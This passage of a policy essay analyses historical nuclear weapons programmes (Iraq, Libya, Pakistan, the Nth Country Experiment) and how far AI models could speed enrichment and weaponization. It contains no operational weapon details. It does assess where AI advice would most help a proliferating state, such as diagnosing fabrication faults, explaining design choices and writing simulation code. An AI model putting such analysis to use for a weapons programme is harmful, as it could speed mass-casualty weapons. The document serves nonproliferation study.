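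The averages also have two limitations. They cover the time from the decision to build a bomb to the first test or usable weapon, so they include weaponization, and the 17-year figure comes from only three countries. The failures are more informative about fissile material. Of the six countries that failed, Hymans thinks only Iraq had made much progress, and Iraq had not produced any highly enriched uranium.

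### Iraq and Libya

Iraq began its dedicated project in 1981, after Israel bombed the unfinished Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest to run it. Over the following decade Iraq spent about $1 billion on it and hid most of the work.

Hymans blames the failure mainly on Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who took over the programme in the mid-1980s. Kamel set impossible deadlines, made rival teams duplicate each other's work, and demanded changes of technical direction that made earlier work nearly useless. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and promised it in one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, an expensive rotor cracked on its first test run. Inspectors who arrived after the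 1991 Gulf War found large, well-equipped facilities. Hymans thinks a motivated, professional team could have used them to build a bomb in a couple of years, but that by then the staff were exhausted, cynical and divided.

Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer in the roundtable, thinks this blames Kamel too much. He dates Kamel's takeover to 1987 and points out that the scientists had made little progress in the six years before that, when Saddam mostly left them alone. Jafar had insisted on his own variant of an electromagnetic enrichment method when a proven version was available, and he had kept his teams from sharing information. Iraq also lacked technical staff and a strong industrial base. Kampani adds that the same regime produced ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons, which would be surprising if its style of rule were enough to ruin any technical project. His argument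 is convincing on the early years, though enriching uranium was probably harder than making these other weapons.

The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a different view in *Unclear Physics*, a history of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes based on archives and interviews. In a War on the Rocks article, *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she explains that the two leaders seldom interfered and had little idea how the work was going. Neither understood nuclear science, and their scientists told them only part of the truth. The Iraqi scientists, in turn, did not always know what the regime wanted from them. Both programmes also had what she calls capacity problems at every stage, from planning to dismantlement.

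These problems were worse in Libya, where Gaddafi had dismantled most of the institutions of the state. The IAEA sent instructors to teach nuclear physics and engineering, but nobody came to the lectures and the instructors gave up. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's report on a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer (VCDNP, 2017), nearly every Libyan initiative stalled, mainly for lack of staff, while the authorities believed they were only five years from a bomb. Iraq did have capable scientists, and Braut-Hegghammer thinks its programme could have succeeded during the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. She thinks both programmes failed mainly because neither leader made the bomb his top priority.

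Hymans disagrees about Iraq's prospects. In 1997 the IAEA estimated that Iraq might have had a first bomb from its own material by 1994 at the earliest, and he thinks even that date is too early. He also believes that Saddam had largely given up on his nuclear scientists by the time he invaded Kuwait. Nobody can settle what would have happened without the war, but the disagreement affects how useful we think help would have been. Advice that saved two or three years might have given Iraq a bomb before the war began if Braut-Hegghammer is right that the country was slow rather than stuck. On Hymans's account, the scientists were in no condition to use such advice.

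### Four possible bottlenecks

The table sets out which cases support each explanation and which count against it.

| Possible bottleneck | Cases that support it | Cases that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Pakistan's six years with stolen plans; Iran's long struggle with the same design; Libya's unused kit | The 14 countries that, by Kemp's count, developed centrifuges with modest resources |
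| Equipment | Pakistan's and Iran's slow progress in making their own parts | Libya, which bought a whole plant; Iraq, which had well-equipped sites |
| Organisation | Iraq under Kamel; Libya; the rivalry within Pakistan's programme; China's success under Nie | Iraq's slow progress before Kamel; the speed of the Soviet project |
| Political will | Sweden and Italy, which developed centrifuges but built no bomb; Libya and Iraq, on Braut-Hegghammer's account | France, which succeeded although its leaders gave the project little support |

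Equipment seems the least likely sticking point. Libya and Iraq both had far more of it than they could use, and Kemp argues that a basic centrifuge needs nothing that exporters can effectively withhold. Export controls still matter to a programme that has chosen a difficult machine, because it must buy parts abroad and risk discovery.

A lack of political will explains why most capable countries have no bomb, but it explains less about those that kept trying. Montgomery says that countries such as Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany only explored the idea, largely because they lacked a clear motivation. Libya may have wanted its programme partly as a bargaining chip. But will is hard to measure, and Hymans warns that it can be a result as well as a cause, since leaders lose interest in programmes that are going badly.

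Poor organisation and a lack of tacit knowledge are the strongest candidates for what held states back. They are hard to tell apart, because a programme that frightens its staff or keeps changing direction also stops them learning from practice and from one another's failures. South Africa's programme let its scientists learn in these ways, and they produced enough material for seven weapons using an enrichment method that nobody had ever applied on an industrial scale. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* describes how successful programmes nearly always rely on their own citizens, many of whom trained abroad and then returned.

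In these cases, organisation probably determined whether a committed state could enrich uranium at all, while tacit knowledge and the choice of machine had more effect on how long it took. The evidence for this is thin because there are only a few cases, historians still disagree about the best documented of them, and Libya lacked so many things at once that almost any explanation fits.

### What technical advice could change

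Advice could most directly make up for missing tacit knowledge. Pakistan's engineers had drawings that didn't explain the reasons for the design. An adviser who understood it could have explained some of them, pointed out errors in the plans or recommended staying with the simpler machine. Someone might also have talked Jafar out of his unproven method, if he had been willing to listen. An AI model that could give such advice would be more useful than a stolen blueprint, because engineers could ask it questions and describe what had gone wrong. They would still have to make the parts and run the machines themselves, and that work would teach them much of what they needed to learn.

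Advice could ease an equipment shortage only indirectly, for example by helping a programme avoid parts it could not make, because advice could not supply the metals or machine tools.

Organisation would be much harder to improve. Obeidi already knew that 45 days was absurd, but he had no superior he could safely tell. A leader could put the same question to an AI model, whose answer would not be distorted by fear of him, and this might have given Saddam or Gaddafi a more honest picture of their programmes. But neither man could have checked the answer, and a more honest estimate might not have moved Kamel, who cut even Obeidi's promise of one year to 45 days. Good technical advice also could not have helped Libya recruit the students who stayed away from the IAEA's lectures there.

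Technical advice has almost no effect on political will, except that a leader who expected a quicker or cheaper programme might be more willing to start one. On this record, an AI adviser would have most helped countries like Pakistan and Iran, which had capable engineers and persistent governments but lost years to a bad design. It would have done little for the countries in Kemp's study that needed only two years anyway, and even less for Libya, which already had instructions but too few people to follow them.

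## What is hard about turning fissile material into a tested weapon?

Pakistan's history is the closest thing to a test of how much work remains once a state has fissile material. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, thinks this did little to speed Pakistan up, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the device. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, quotes an American official who compared the blueprints to a recipe, which does not guarantee a cake on the first attempt.

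If the reports are right, Pakistan had a proven design and some fissile material but still needed several years to build a weapon. This suggests that much of the work of weaponization remains even with a proven design.

### Judgement learned in laboratories

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the best-known case for the importance of tacit knowledge. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them back would have to do something closer to reinventing than copying them. MacKenzie's book sets out the evidence, drawn from the history of weapons programmes and interviews with designers at the American weapons laboratories.

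By the spring of 1943, physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, understood the idea of the bomb well enough to predict that it would be at least a thousand times as powerful as a chemical explosive. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought building the bomb would be easy once the material was available. Early plans provided for 18 physicists and 20 assistants, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

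Some of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but most of it came from the physicists having underestimated the engineering. In 1944 they also discovered that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny laboratory samples they had studied, and they had to abandon their planned plutonium weapon. Their work on its replacement was at first too formal and mathematical. Geoffrey Taylor, a British scientist who had long studied how fluids move, gave them much of the physical intuition they lacked.

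By the late 1980s the laboratories had far better theory and the fastest computers in the world, yet designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still relied on judgement, a feel for what would work and which parts of a calculation to trust. One designer had tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook but could not. A physicist with a relevant background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about 50 good designers, and another estimated about 70. Younger designers learned by working beside older ones, who checked their results against long experience of tests.

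The designers had reason to stress their own judgement, since some of this testimony was part of a campaign against a complete ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie replies that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend calculation. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons, in which a small change can ruin performance. Small changes matter less in larger, simpler weapons, so a state building its first weapon would need less of this judgement.

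### The Nth Country Experiment

The American government had already tried to find out how far a beginner could get using only published knowledge. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, the country's second weapons laboratory, began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to acquire the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a group that publishes declassified documents, has released the small part of the record that the government will disclose.

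Livermore gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory chose them for their ignorance of the subject. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon that, in small numbers, would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations". They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but not classified information. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, so that nobody could reveal an answer through a facial expression.

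The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took about three years, although the team worked part-time and did about three person-years of work in total. They chose a plutonium weapon over a simpler uranium one that they said they could have finished much sooner, partly because the harder problem appealed to them. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

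Dobson and Selden finished their final report in December 1966, and their design was put through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They learned the result only after their last briefing, when James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its yield would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. It was too big for a missile, but an aircraft or a truck could have carried it.

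However, nobody built any part of the design, though it apparently contained enough detail for a machine shop to work from. The team handled no plutonium, and the "test" was an assessment by experts rather than an explosion. Frank himself warned against the idea that a few pages could pass on the secret of the bomb. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

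The team was also less isolated than a team in a small country would be. Nautilus reports that the team sent proposed tests in writing to anonymous weapons designers, so it had some expert feedback. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have succeeded, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

Even so, the result is strong evidence about how hard design is. A government that can enrich uranium can almost certainly find a few very good physicists, and it now has far better computers and more published literature than Dobson and Selden had. Producing a basic design on paper is mainly a matter of explicit knowledge for such a government, which limits what AI can add at that stage. If three newcomers could do the work from a library in the 1960s, a model that did it today would save a capable state a few person-years of effort, which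 the state could easily supply itself.

### Fabrication

The physicists' success is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument if most of the difficulty lies in building the weapon. Two early programmes had unusually good information about the American bomb, but copying it was still laborious for both.

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for it while working at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, the leading Soviet designer, later said that this information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, even though he had decided that copying the American bomb would be safer than using his team's own design. Officials questioned why he needed the 70 people he first asked for, but he eventually needed several times that number. His scientists also knew little about production, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer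 had to take charge of it.

Besides papers, Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos as members of its wartime mission. They helped write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They could list the components and explain the principles, but they often did not know how to make the parts, because no member of the mission had seen everything. By 1952 more than 1,000 staff were working on the weapon. The British also gave up on making an exact copy of the American bomb, partly because they considered the American way of loading it onto an aircraft unsafe.

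The table gives MacKenzie's approximate dates for the first programmes to test a weapon and what is known about the outside help they had with design.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Outside help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | A British mission |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Documents from Fuchs |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Former Los Alamos staff |
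| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Some papers left by Soviet experts |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |

Every later programme took longer than the original, as one would expect if each had to relearn its skills. But each also had to produce its own fissile material in that time, and the programmes differed in funding and urgency. MacKenzie accepts that nobody can tell from this record how long design and fabrication alone would have taken.

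Livermore's early years avoid this problem, because the laboratory could draw on the American stock of material. Its cleared staff could also read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two weapons failed in 1953, the first so badly that it left its test tower standing, and it had no successful test until March 1955. But Livermore had chosen unfamiliar designs. Its failures show how badly experts can go wrong when they try something new, but they are weaker evidence about how a beginner would do with a proven design.

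Some of the record counts against a strong version of the tacit knowledge argument. As far as MacKenzie could establish in the mid-1990s, every other country's first test had succeeded. Most of these teams had never met anyone who had helped build a bomb, so they must have relearned what they needed by experiment. They had also spent heavily to make sure of success, since the material in a first weapon cost far more than extra design work.

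Even experienced manufacturers cannot write down everything needed to make a weapon. American weapons staff said that their documents had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical copy, and that workers in the production plants learned to work out what was missing. If a part arrived with a small scratch, for example, a designer had to decide whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon.

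Machines now do some of this skilled work. Dennis compares this to the standard laboratory method for copying DNA, which once needed a technician with "golden hands" and now needs only a machine that any laboratory can buy. An ordinary computer can also do in moments the calculations that women at Los Alamos worked through by hand. A new programme would therefore probably have less to learn today than the programmes of the 1940s and 1950s did.

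Iraq provides the best evidence of how far a state can get by buying what it needs. Its weapons designers searched the published literature thoroughly, acquired relevant computer programs and bought much of the specialised equipment they wanted from Western companies. By 1991 they had produced at least five designs. An American weapons designer judged them all primitive but thought each one better than the last. Iraq had still not settled on a practical design, and one inspector said he would not want to be nearby if the weapon fell off a desk. MacKenzie attributes the slow progress mainly to a shortage of skilled people. Iraq also apparently wanted a weapon small enough for a missile, a harder task that Dobson and Selden never attempted.

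### Why simulations depend on tests

A state cannot fully replace practical experience with computer simulation. Designers call their simulation programs "codes", and by the 1990s a modern American code had between 100,000 and a million lines. The underlying physics is well established, but no computer can follow every process in an explosion exactly, so each code simplifies some processes and leaves out others. One designer said that the codes accounted for at best 95 percent of what happened, and sometimes only half.

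To compensate, designers run a code on a weapon that has already been tested, compare the prediction with the measurements, and adjust quantities that theory alone cannot supply. Nobody uses a new code until it reproduces the results of earlier tests. Even then, designers considered a prediction quite good if the energy released came within 25 percent of it. Between 10 and 30 percent of American tests served mainly to check the physics in the codes rather than to try out a particular weapon.

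A code can match past tests and still be wrong. A test measures the total outcome of many processes that happen almost at once, and instruments cannot go inside the device without spoiling it. One code could overstate an early process and understate a later one, while another makes the opposite errors, and both could match every past test yet disagree sharply about a new design. Experienced designers know roughly how far they can move from tested weapons before this becomes dangerous. A newcomer with no tests of its own could buy the computer and write the program but would have no test results to adjust it against.

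How much this matters depends on what the state wants to build. Dobson and Selden thought their basic design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. MacKenzie's interviewees were more confident that explicit knowledge was adequate for the step from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, and three of the four countries that took this step after the United States needed less time than the United States had. But all four were testing at the time, so their speed does not show that a state could take this step without testing.

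### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa abandoned its Kalahari test but still built its weapons. It chose the simpler type of uranium weapon and relied on calculations and on trials that produced no nuclear explosion. The United States had likewise used a bomb of the same basic type on Hiroshima without testing it first. Dennis attributes that decision to a shortage of uranium, since there would not have been enough for another such weapon before January 1946.

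A state with highly enriched uranium therefore does not always need a full test. South Africa dismantled its weapons, so nobody can be certain that they would have worked, but an enemy could hardly have counted on their failure. But weapons of this type are heavy and use their material inefficiently. A government that wanted small warheads for missiles would have much more reason to test.

North Korea tested a plutonium device in October 2006. The US Director of National Intelligence announced that the explosion had released less energy than 1,000 tons of TNT, compared with about 15,000 tons at Hiroshima. North Korea had reportedly told China to expect about 4,000 tons. Outsiders do not know why the yield fell short. The device may have partly failed because of a mistake in design or fabrication, or the designers may have attempted something more ambitious than a simple first bomb.

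Whatever the cause, the test ended the run of successful first tests that MacKenzie had found. A determined state with enough plutonium, years of preparation and access to the open literature apparently missed its own target by a wide margin. It also learned something from the result that it could not have learned by reading. North Korea tested again in 2009 and four more times by 2017, and outside estimates put the 2017 explosion at well over 100,000 tons. Poor early performance delayed the programme but did not stop it, which fits Dennis's description of missing tacit knowledge as a "show slower".

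### AI in the established laboratories

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* describes how American weapon designers now base their confidence that the weapons work on laboratory experiments, supercomputer codes and agreement among themselves. The country's three weapons laboratories are adding AI to these tools. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at all three. The company described the work broadly as science and nuclear security and did not say that the model would design weapons.

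AI is most likely to be useful in areas of weapons research where a great deal of data has accumulated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, mentions simulated explosions and the ageing and safety of existing weapons. In an essay printed with the report, Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former Pentagon official, argues that AI could speed up weapon design much as it speeds up the design of medicines. He says "the rich will get richer", because this would require substantial data on how nuclear weapons perform. The United States has the most such data, though Russia, Britain and France might benefit too.

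An AI system trained on test results can quickly estimate how a design similar to the tested ones would behave, which saves designers from running many slow simulations. A state building its first weapon has no test results to train it on. It could train a system on its own simulations, but the system would only reproduce any mistakes in them. Long therefore expects AI to contribute little to the spread of nuclear weapons to new states. He makes a possible exception for China, which already has nuclear weapons and can afford the computing but has carried out far fewer tests than the United States or Russia. Montgomery expects a similar pattern with 3-D printing, which he thinks is more likely to improve the arsenals of advanced nuclear states than to create new nuclear states.

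Long's argument has two weak points. First, a model trained on secret test data would retain some of that information, so a newcomer that stole one might gain a great deal. American officials have long feared the theft of the codes for the same reason. Second, the argument mainly concerns improvements to advanced weapons. A state that wanted a basic bomb would need less data, and it might get more use from a general-purpose model that could explain a textbook or help find the cause of a failed experiment. The laboratories' use of AI does not show whether current models can do this well.

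### How much of weaponization is a knowledge problem?

Once a state has fissile material, the main thing it lacks is know-how, if that includes skill, as the rival view holds. It also needs equipment and a safe place to work, but the Iraqi and Pakistani cases suggest that skill is harder to acquire than either.

Advice could help with only some of this work. Good physicists can produce a basic design without help. A team learns fabrication by making parts and seeing them fail, although an adviser who could explain the failures might shorten the process considerably. An adviser could not supply test results, because they do not exist until someone carries out the test, and other countries keep theirs secret.

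An AI adviser could save little time for a strong industrial state such as Japan, but more for a state with fissile material and few experienced engineers. Weaponization is hard to observe, so even a few months saved could matter to governments trying to stop it.

The experts states try to hire show what kind of help they value. Dennis cites a 2011 IAEA report indicating that Iran had brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers one specialised part of the work. Such a teacher can watch the engineers work and correct their mistakes on the spot. A chatbot depends on what the engineers notice and report, and inexperienced engineers may not know which details matter.

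## Can AI models supply the know-how that weapons programmes lack?

An AI model cannot demonstrate a manual task, as a visiting weapons scientist can. How much this matters depends on what kind of tacit knowledge a programme lacks, because experts could easily put into words some of what they never write down.

### Kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective knowledge. Relational knowledge could be put into words, but experts may keep it secret, assume everyone already has it, find it easier to point to something than to describe it, think it too laborious to write out, or not realise that it matters. Somatic knowledge is bodily, like a welder's feel for the torch. People acquire collective knowledge by living or working in a community that shares it, as children learn how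 close to stand to a stranger.

An earlier study by Collins shows how much can depend on a detail that can be put into words. In the early 1970s he followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser from published descriptions. He found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone. Every successful builder had dealt with someone who already had one. One difficulty was that certain wires had to be short, and some builders had kept them short without knowing that it mattered. Once somebody noticed this requirement, they could explain it to others in a single sentence.

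An AI model has the best chance of replacing an expert when the missing knowledge is of this kind, which experts could put into words but haven't. A model trained on many accounts of faults in similar equipment might suggest checking the wires even if nobody had written down that this laser needed short ones. Pakistan's stolen centrifuge drawings lacked the reasons behind the design, which Urenco's designers could also have explained in conversation.

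Advice is much less useful for manual skill, which comes from practice. But a programme can sometimes buy a machine that does the job instead, as laboratories did when machines took over work that had required technicians with "golden hands". Whether a state can get the machine then depends on the supply of equipment and on export controls, and a model could at most help to program it.

Weapons designers learn judgement from older colleagues. This knowledge is mostly social, which may be why the American designer who tried to write it down could not. Collins saw no way to build a machine that could acquire such collective knowledge, but he was writing before today's language models. Their fluent conversation suggests that a machine can absorb much of a society's unstated knowledge from its texts. This is much less likely to work for a small community of designers whose writings are nearly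 all secret.

### What a model could do for a weapons team

AI models would probably help most by finding faults. A team could give a model its records of measurements, photographs and broken parts from a workshop or pilot plant and ask for likely causes. The US weapons laboratories evidently expect some benefit from automating this kind of work. Scientific American reports that the US Department of Energy plans an automated system to schedule experiments, steer them in real time and run live diagnostics. The article mentions the plan alongside a Los Alamos facility that takes high-speed x-ray films of mock weapon materials. However, these laboratories can compare a new result with decades of data, which a new programme lacks.

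An invented example shows how much time better diagnosis could save. Suppose a team needs 20 attempts to make a part that works, and each attempt takes six weeks to build and run and four weeks to work out what went wrong. The effort takes 200 weeks. If a model only halves the diagnosis time, the total falls by a fifth, to 160 weeks. If the team also learns more from each failure and needs only 15 attempts, the total falls to 120 weeks. Most of that time is building and running, which advice does not speed up. Each wrong diagnosis that the team believes could also add another attempt.

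A model could also explain why an earlier designer made a particular choice. It would usually have to infer the reason from general engineering, since its training data may not include the designer's own account. If the inference was right, it could help engineers decide whether to copy the feature. But language models also give plausible but false explanations, so Pakistan's engineers would have had to test each one or judge it from their own experience. The help would therefore have been greatest for a team that was already fairly good.

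Writing and running simulation programs is the most familiar of these jobs, because programmers already use AI models for it every day. This help would save a new weapons programme some work. Allison and Herzog argue that teams can increasingly simulate calculations and design checks that once required great human effort or full-scale testing. They are right about much of the effort, but teams would still need test results to adjust a simulation against. A state could correct some parts of its simulation using experiments that produce no nuclear yield, but the parts that describe the nuclear explosion itself would remain much less certain.

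AI could also help preserve knowledge when experienced people retire or die. A programme could record interviews with them, store their notes and let younger staff question a model that searches the collection. At Livermore, for example, a newcomer could search the designers' past answers to the production plants to see how an experienced designer dealt with a scratched part. If this worked well, it would weaken MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". But a programme needs the records first, so this use mainly helps states that already have weapons, along with long-running programmes that are losing staff.

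Translation is a smaller benefit. In its essay *ChatGPT*, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies judged that a model trained only on public information was unlikely to reveal sensitive secrets but could still lower the knowledge barrier by combining that information and making it readable in other languages. A government can hire translators, so this probably matters less to a state than to a small group. Still, engineers who can ask a model about foreign literature in their own language might notice things a translator would not think to pass on.

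### What nuclear experts expect

The most systematic attempt to ask specialists about this is *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The year-long study, paid for by the US Department of Defense's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, examined how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. After a literature review and preliminary interviews, Bajema and Zarka sent specialists a survey of about 150 questions, some answered on a scale and some in the respondents' own words. They then held a workshop to discuss the results and work through possible scenarios.

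Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions. They included engineers, policy specialists and AI researchers from government, universities and companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries. Respondents could skip questions outside their expertise.

Bajema and Zarka divide a weapons programme into five stages. The table combines the experts' answers on nuclear weapons with the possible uses that the study identified.

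| Stage | Where AI might help | What limits the help |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulation and 3-D modelling; searching the scientific literature | Design data are mostly classified |
| Acquisition | Finding suppliers and weak points in supply chains; hiding purchases | AI cannot provide fissile material |
| Production | Adjusting and troubleshooting enrichment; making non-nuclear parts | Little relevant data; complex processes; doubts about printing the most sensitive parts |
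| Weaponization | Checking quality; simulations in place of some physical tests | Hands-on experience of assembly; designs that work on a computer may fail in practice |
| Delivery | Guidance, targeting and maintenance | Most useful to states that already have weapons and missiles |

Most respondents agreed that predictive AI, which finds patterns in existing data, could help with nuclear weapons design if good data were available. They expected less from generative AI, which produces new text, images or designs and includes chatbots. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI may make a nuclear weapons programme more efficient, but that it does not greatly reduce the programme's cost or risk, or enable people to build a bomb who could not otherwise do so. They describe AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser" across all the weapons they studied.

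Tacit knowledge is one of their main reasons. They accept that AI can make some expert insight explicit and suggest ways to find a fault, but they doubt that it can replace dexterity, intuition or the ability to improvise. They also expect AI to create some new tacit knowledge, because teams have to learn how to work with it. Several of the experts they interviewed said that somebody who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably in no position to use the answers. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI could enable an amateur bomb-maker, but it applies much less to a government laboratory, whose questions would not be basic.

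According to the study, weapons programmes may also have little reason to use AI. Many of the technical problems have had good solutions for decades, and the experts thought that proliferators usually prefer proven methods to experiments. A custom system costs money and requires expertise in both AI and nuclear engineering, and specialists in the two fields seldom work in the same team. This argument is convincing for custom systems but weaker for a general-purpose model that an engineer already uses for other work and can consult at almost no cost.

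The study is less clear about which states would gain most. In their main argument, Bajema and Zarka expect the largest gains to go to states with their own expertise, money and secret data, because these states can build custom systems. But in their analysis of nuclear trends, they suggest that countries newly seeking nuclear weapons might gain more than established nuclear powers, whose designs are already highly refined. Both could be true if the main beneficiaries were states with capable engineers and some useful data but no finished weapon. Pakistan in the 1970s and Iran for much of its enrichment programme were roughly in that position.

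Expert opinion is only moderate evidence here. The groups were small and not randomly sampled, and most of the experts had probably never seen a weapons team use a current AI model. The published report summarises the nuclear answers in phrases such as "most respondents", without saying how many disagreed. Nuclear experts may also judge AI by models they tried a year or more earlier, and Bajema and Zarka warn that the slow pace of the nuclear field can make its experts complacent about AI. They add that their assessment could change quickly if AI were combined with robotics, or if models came to match human knowledge in every field. The respondents' views on the nuclear side deserve more weight than their views on AI, because the physical difficulties they describe have changed little in decades.

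### Will the technology take hold?

Montgomery reaches a similar conclusion from history. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages and argues that its effect can fade at each one. New users get access to the technology (diffusion), put it to wide use (adoption) and change their existing systems to fit it (integration). Other governments then respond to contain its effects (stabilization).

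The obstacles differ at each stage. Export controls and better computer security can limit diffusion. Adoption may fail because the users lack tacit knowledge, because the technology is complicated, or because their country lacks the schools and industries it requires. Integration may fail because the programme is badly governed, cannot make its own parts or has no strong reason to continue. It is also hard to switch a programme built around one enrichment method to another. Even if a programme integrates the technology, governments may limit its effect through arms control agreements or other measures.

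Montgomery cites research that counted at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, and considers their success limited. The Khan network is his main case. He thinks the states that ask for help are often those least able to use it. He points out that the same AI tools might help a programme develop centrifuge parts quickly and help its opponents find the factory that makes them. He therefore expects emerging technologies to have a small net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons.

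Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's cases mostly concern hardware, and that general-purpose AI will spread faster and reach people who already know how to use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where civilian drone racers became the core of the country's military drone operations. They also argue that, although companies have no commercial reason to build an AI tool specifically for bombs, they have strong reasons to build models that are good at mathematics, programming and science. These models would gain skills that matter for weapons even if nobody wanted them to. In their worst case, leading models could rival whole weapon design teams within a few years.

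The reply is clearly right about diffusion. A centrifuge has to cross a border, where inspectors may find it, but anyone can use a commercial AI model over the internet or download an open-weight one. Export controls that slow the spread of machine parts do little to restrict software that millions of people use for ordinary work.

The reply is only partly convincing on adoption. Ukraine's army needed the racers' skill in flying small drones, but knowing how to use a chatbot is not the scarce skill in a nuclear programme. A better parallel would be a metallurgist in civilian industry who uses AI every day to solve problems with alloys, since she would bring experience of both metallurgy and AI if her government recruited her. Montgomery's argument is also weaker for AI than for blueprints, because engineers can ask a model to adapt a process to the materials and machine tools they have. If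 the model's answers are good enough, this removes one of the main reasons borrowed technology has failed in the past.

Montgomery's argument remains strong at the integration stage, since a chatbot would not have fixed Iraq's bad management or Libya's shortage of staff. Allison and Herzog do not explain how AI would help a badly run programme, except by making a bomb look easier to build and so perhaps more attractive to the programme's leaders. Their argument best fits states where Montgomery's obstacles to integration are already low, such as those with a stable government and a strong civilian nuclear industry.

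### Tests of models on nuclear questions

Neither argument is based on measurements of what AI models can do. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2024) proposed questions for judging whether a language model helps with weapons of mass destruction. They include whether it can produce relevant output, whether it adds anything to what a user could find online, and whether it can hold and pass on tacit knowledge. Public tests have dealt mostly with the first two questions.

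OpenAI gave specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks access to GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, as part of months of testing for the model's worst uses (*What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, reported that the testers could sometimes finish their research several hours sooner with GPT-4 than with a search engine. But many of the model's answers were too vague to use, impractical, or contained errors that could delay someone who relied on them. Saving a few hours of reading makes almost no difference to a programme that lasts years, and GPT-4 is now very old, so the result is mainly a record of where testing started.

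In December 2024, OpenAI reported separate tests of its o1 model on nuclear topics. Experts asked the model structured questions about nuclear engineering, weapons, materials and security, and rated its answers on criteria including accuracy and technical insight. They used only unclassified information. OpenAI warned that this limited how well it could judge the model's ability to help with nuclear weapons, and suggested that the US government could carry out a fuller assessment. This seriously weakens the tests as evidence about help to states, because testers without classified information can check an answer against a textbook but often cannot tell whether it would help a weapons engineer avoid a mistake that no textbook describes.

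In 2025 the nuclear weapons historian Alex Wellerstein published critiques of bomb diagrams that chatbots had produced. Such diagrams attract attention but are a poor measure of uplift. Schematic drawings of nuclear weapons have been public for decades, so a correct one would add little, and a model that draws one incorrectly might still help an engineer with a machining problem.

The US government can test models against secret information. Anthropic's post *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that nuclear risk is hard for a private company to evaluate alone because the information is so sensitive. The company therefore asked the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, to assess its models. But the public learns very little from these assessments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025)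 stated that the company does not publish the results and receives only high-level measures and guidance from the agency. The secrecy is understandable, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help a weapons programme. But outsiders cannot tell whether the officials asked the model to answer a novice's questions or to work with an experienced engineer over several weeks. The second would be a much better test of whether a model could help a state.

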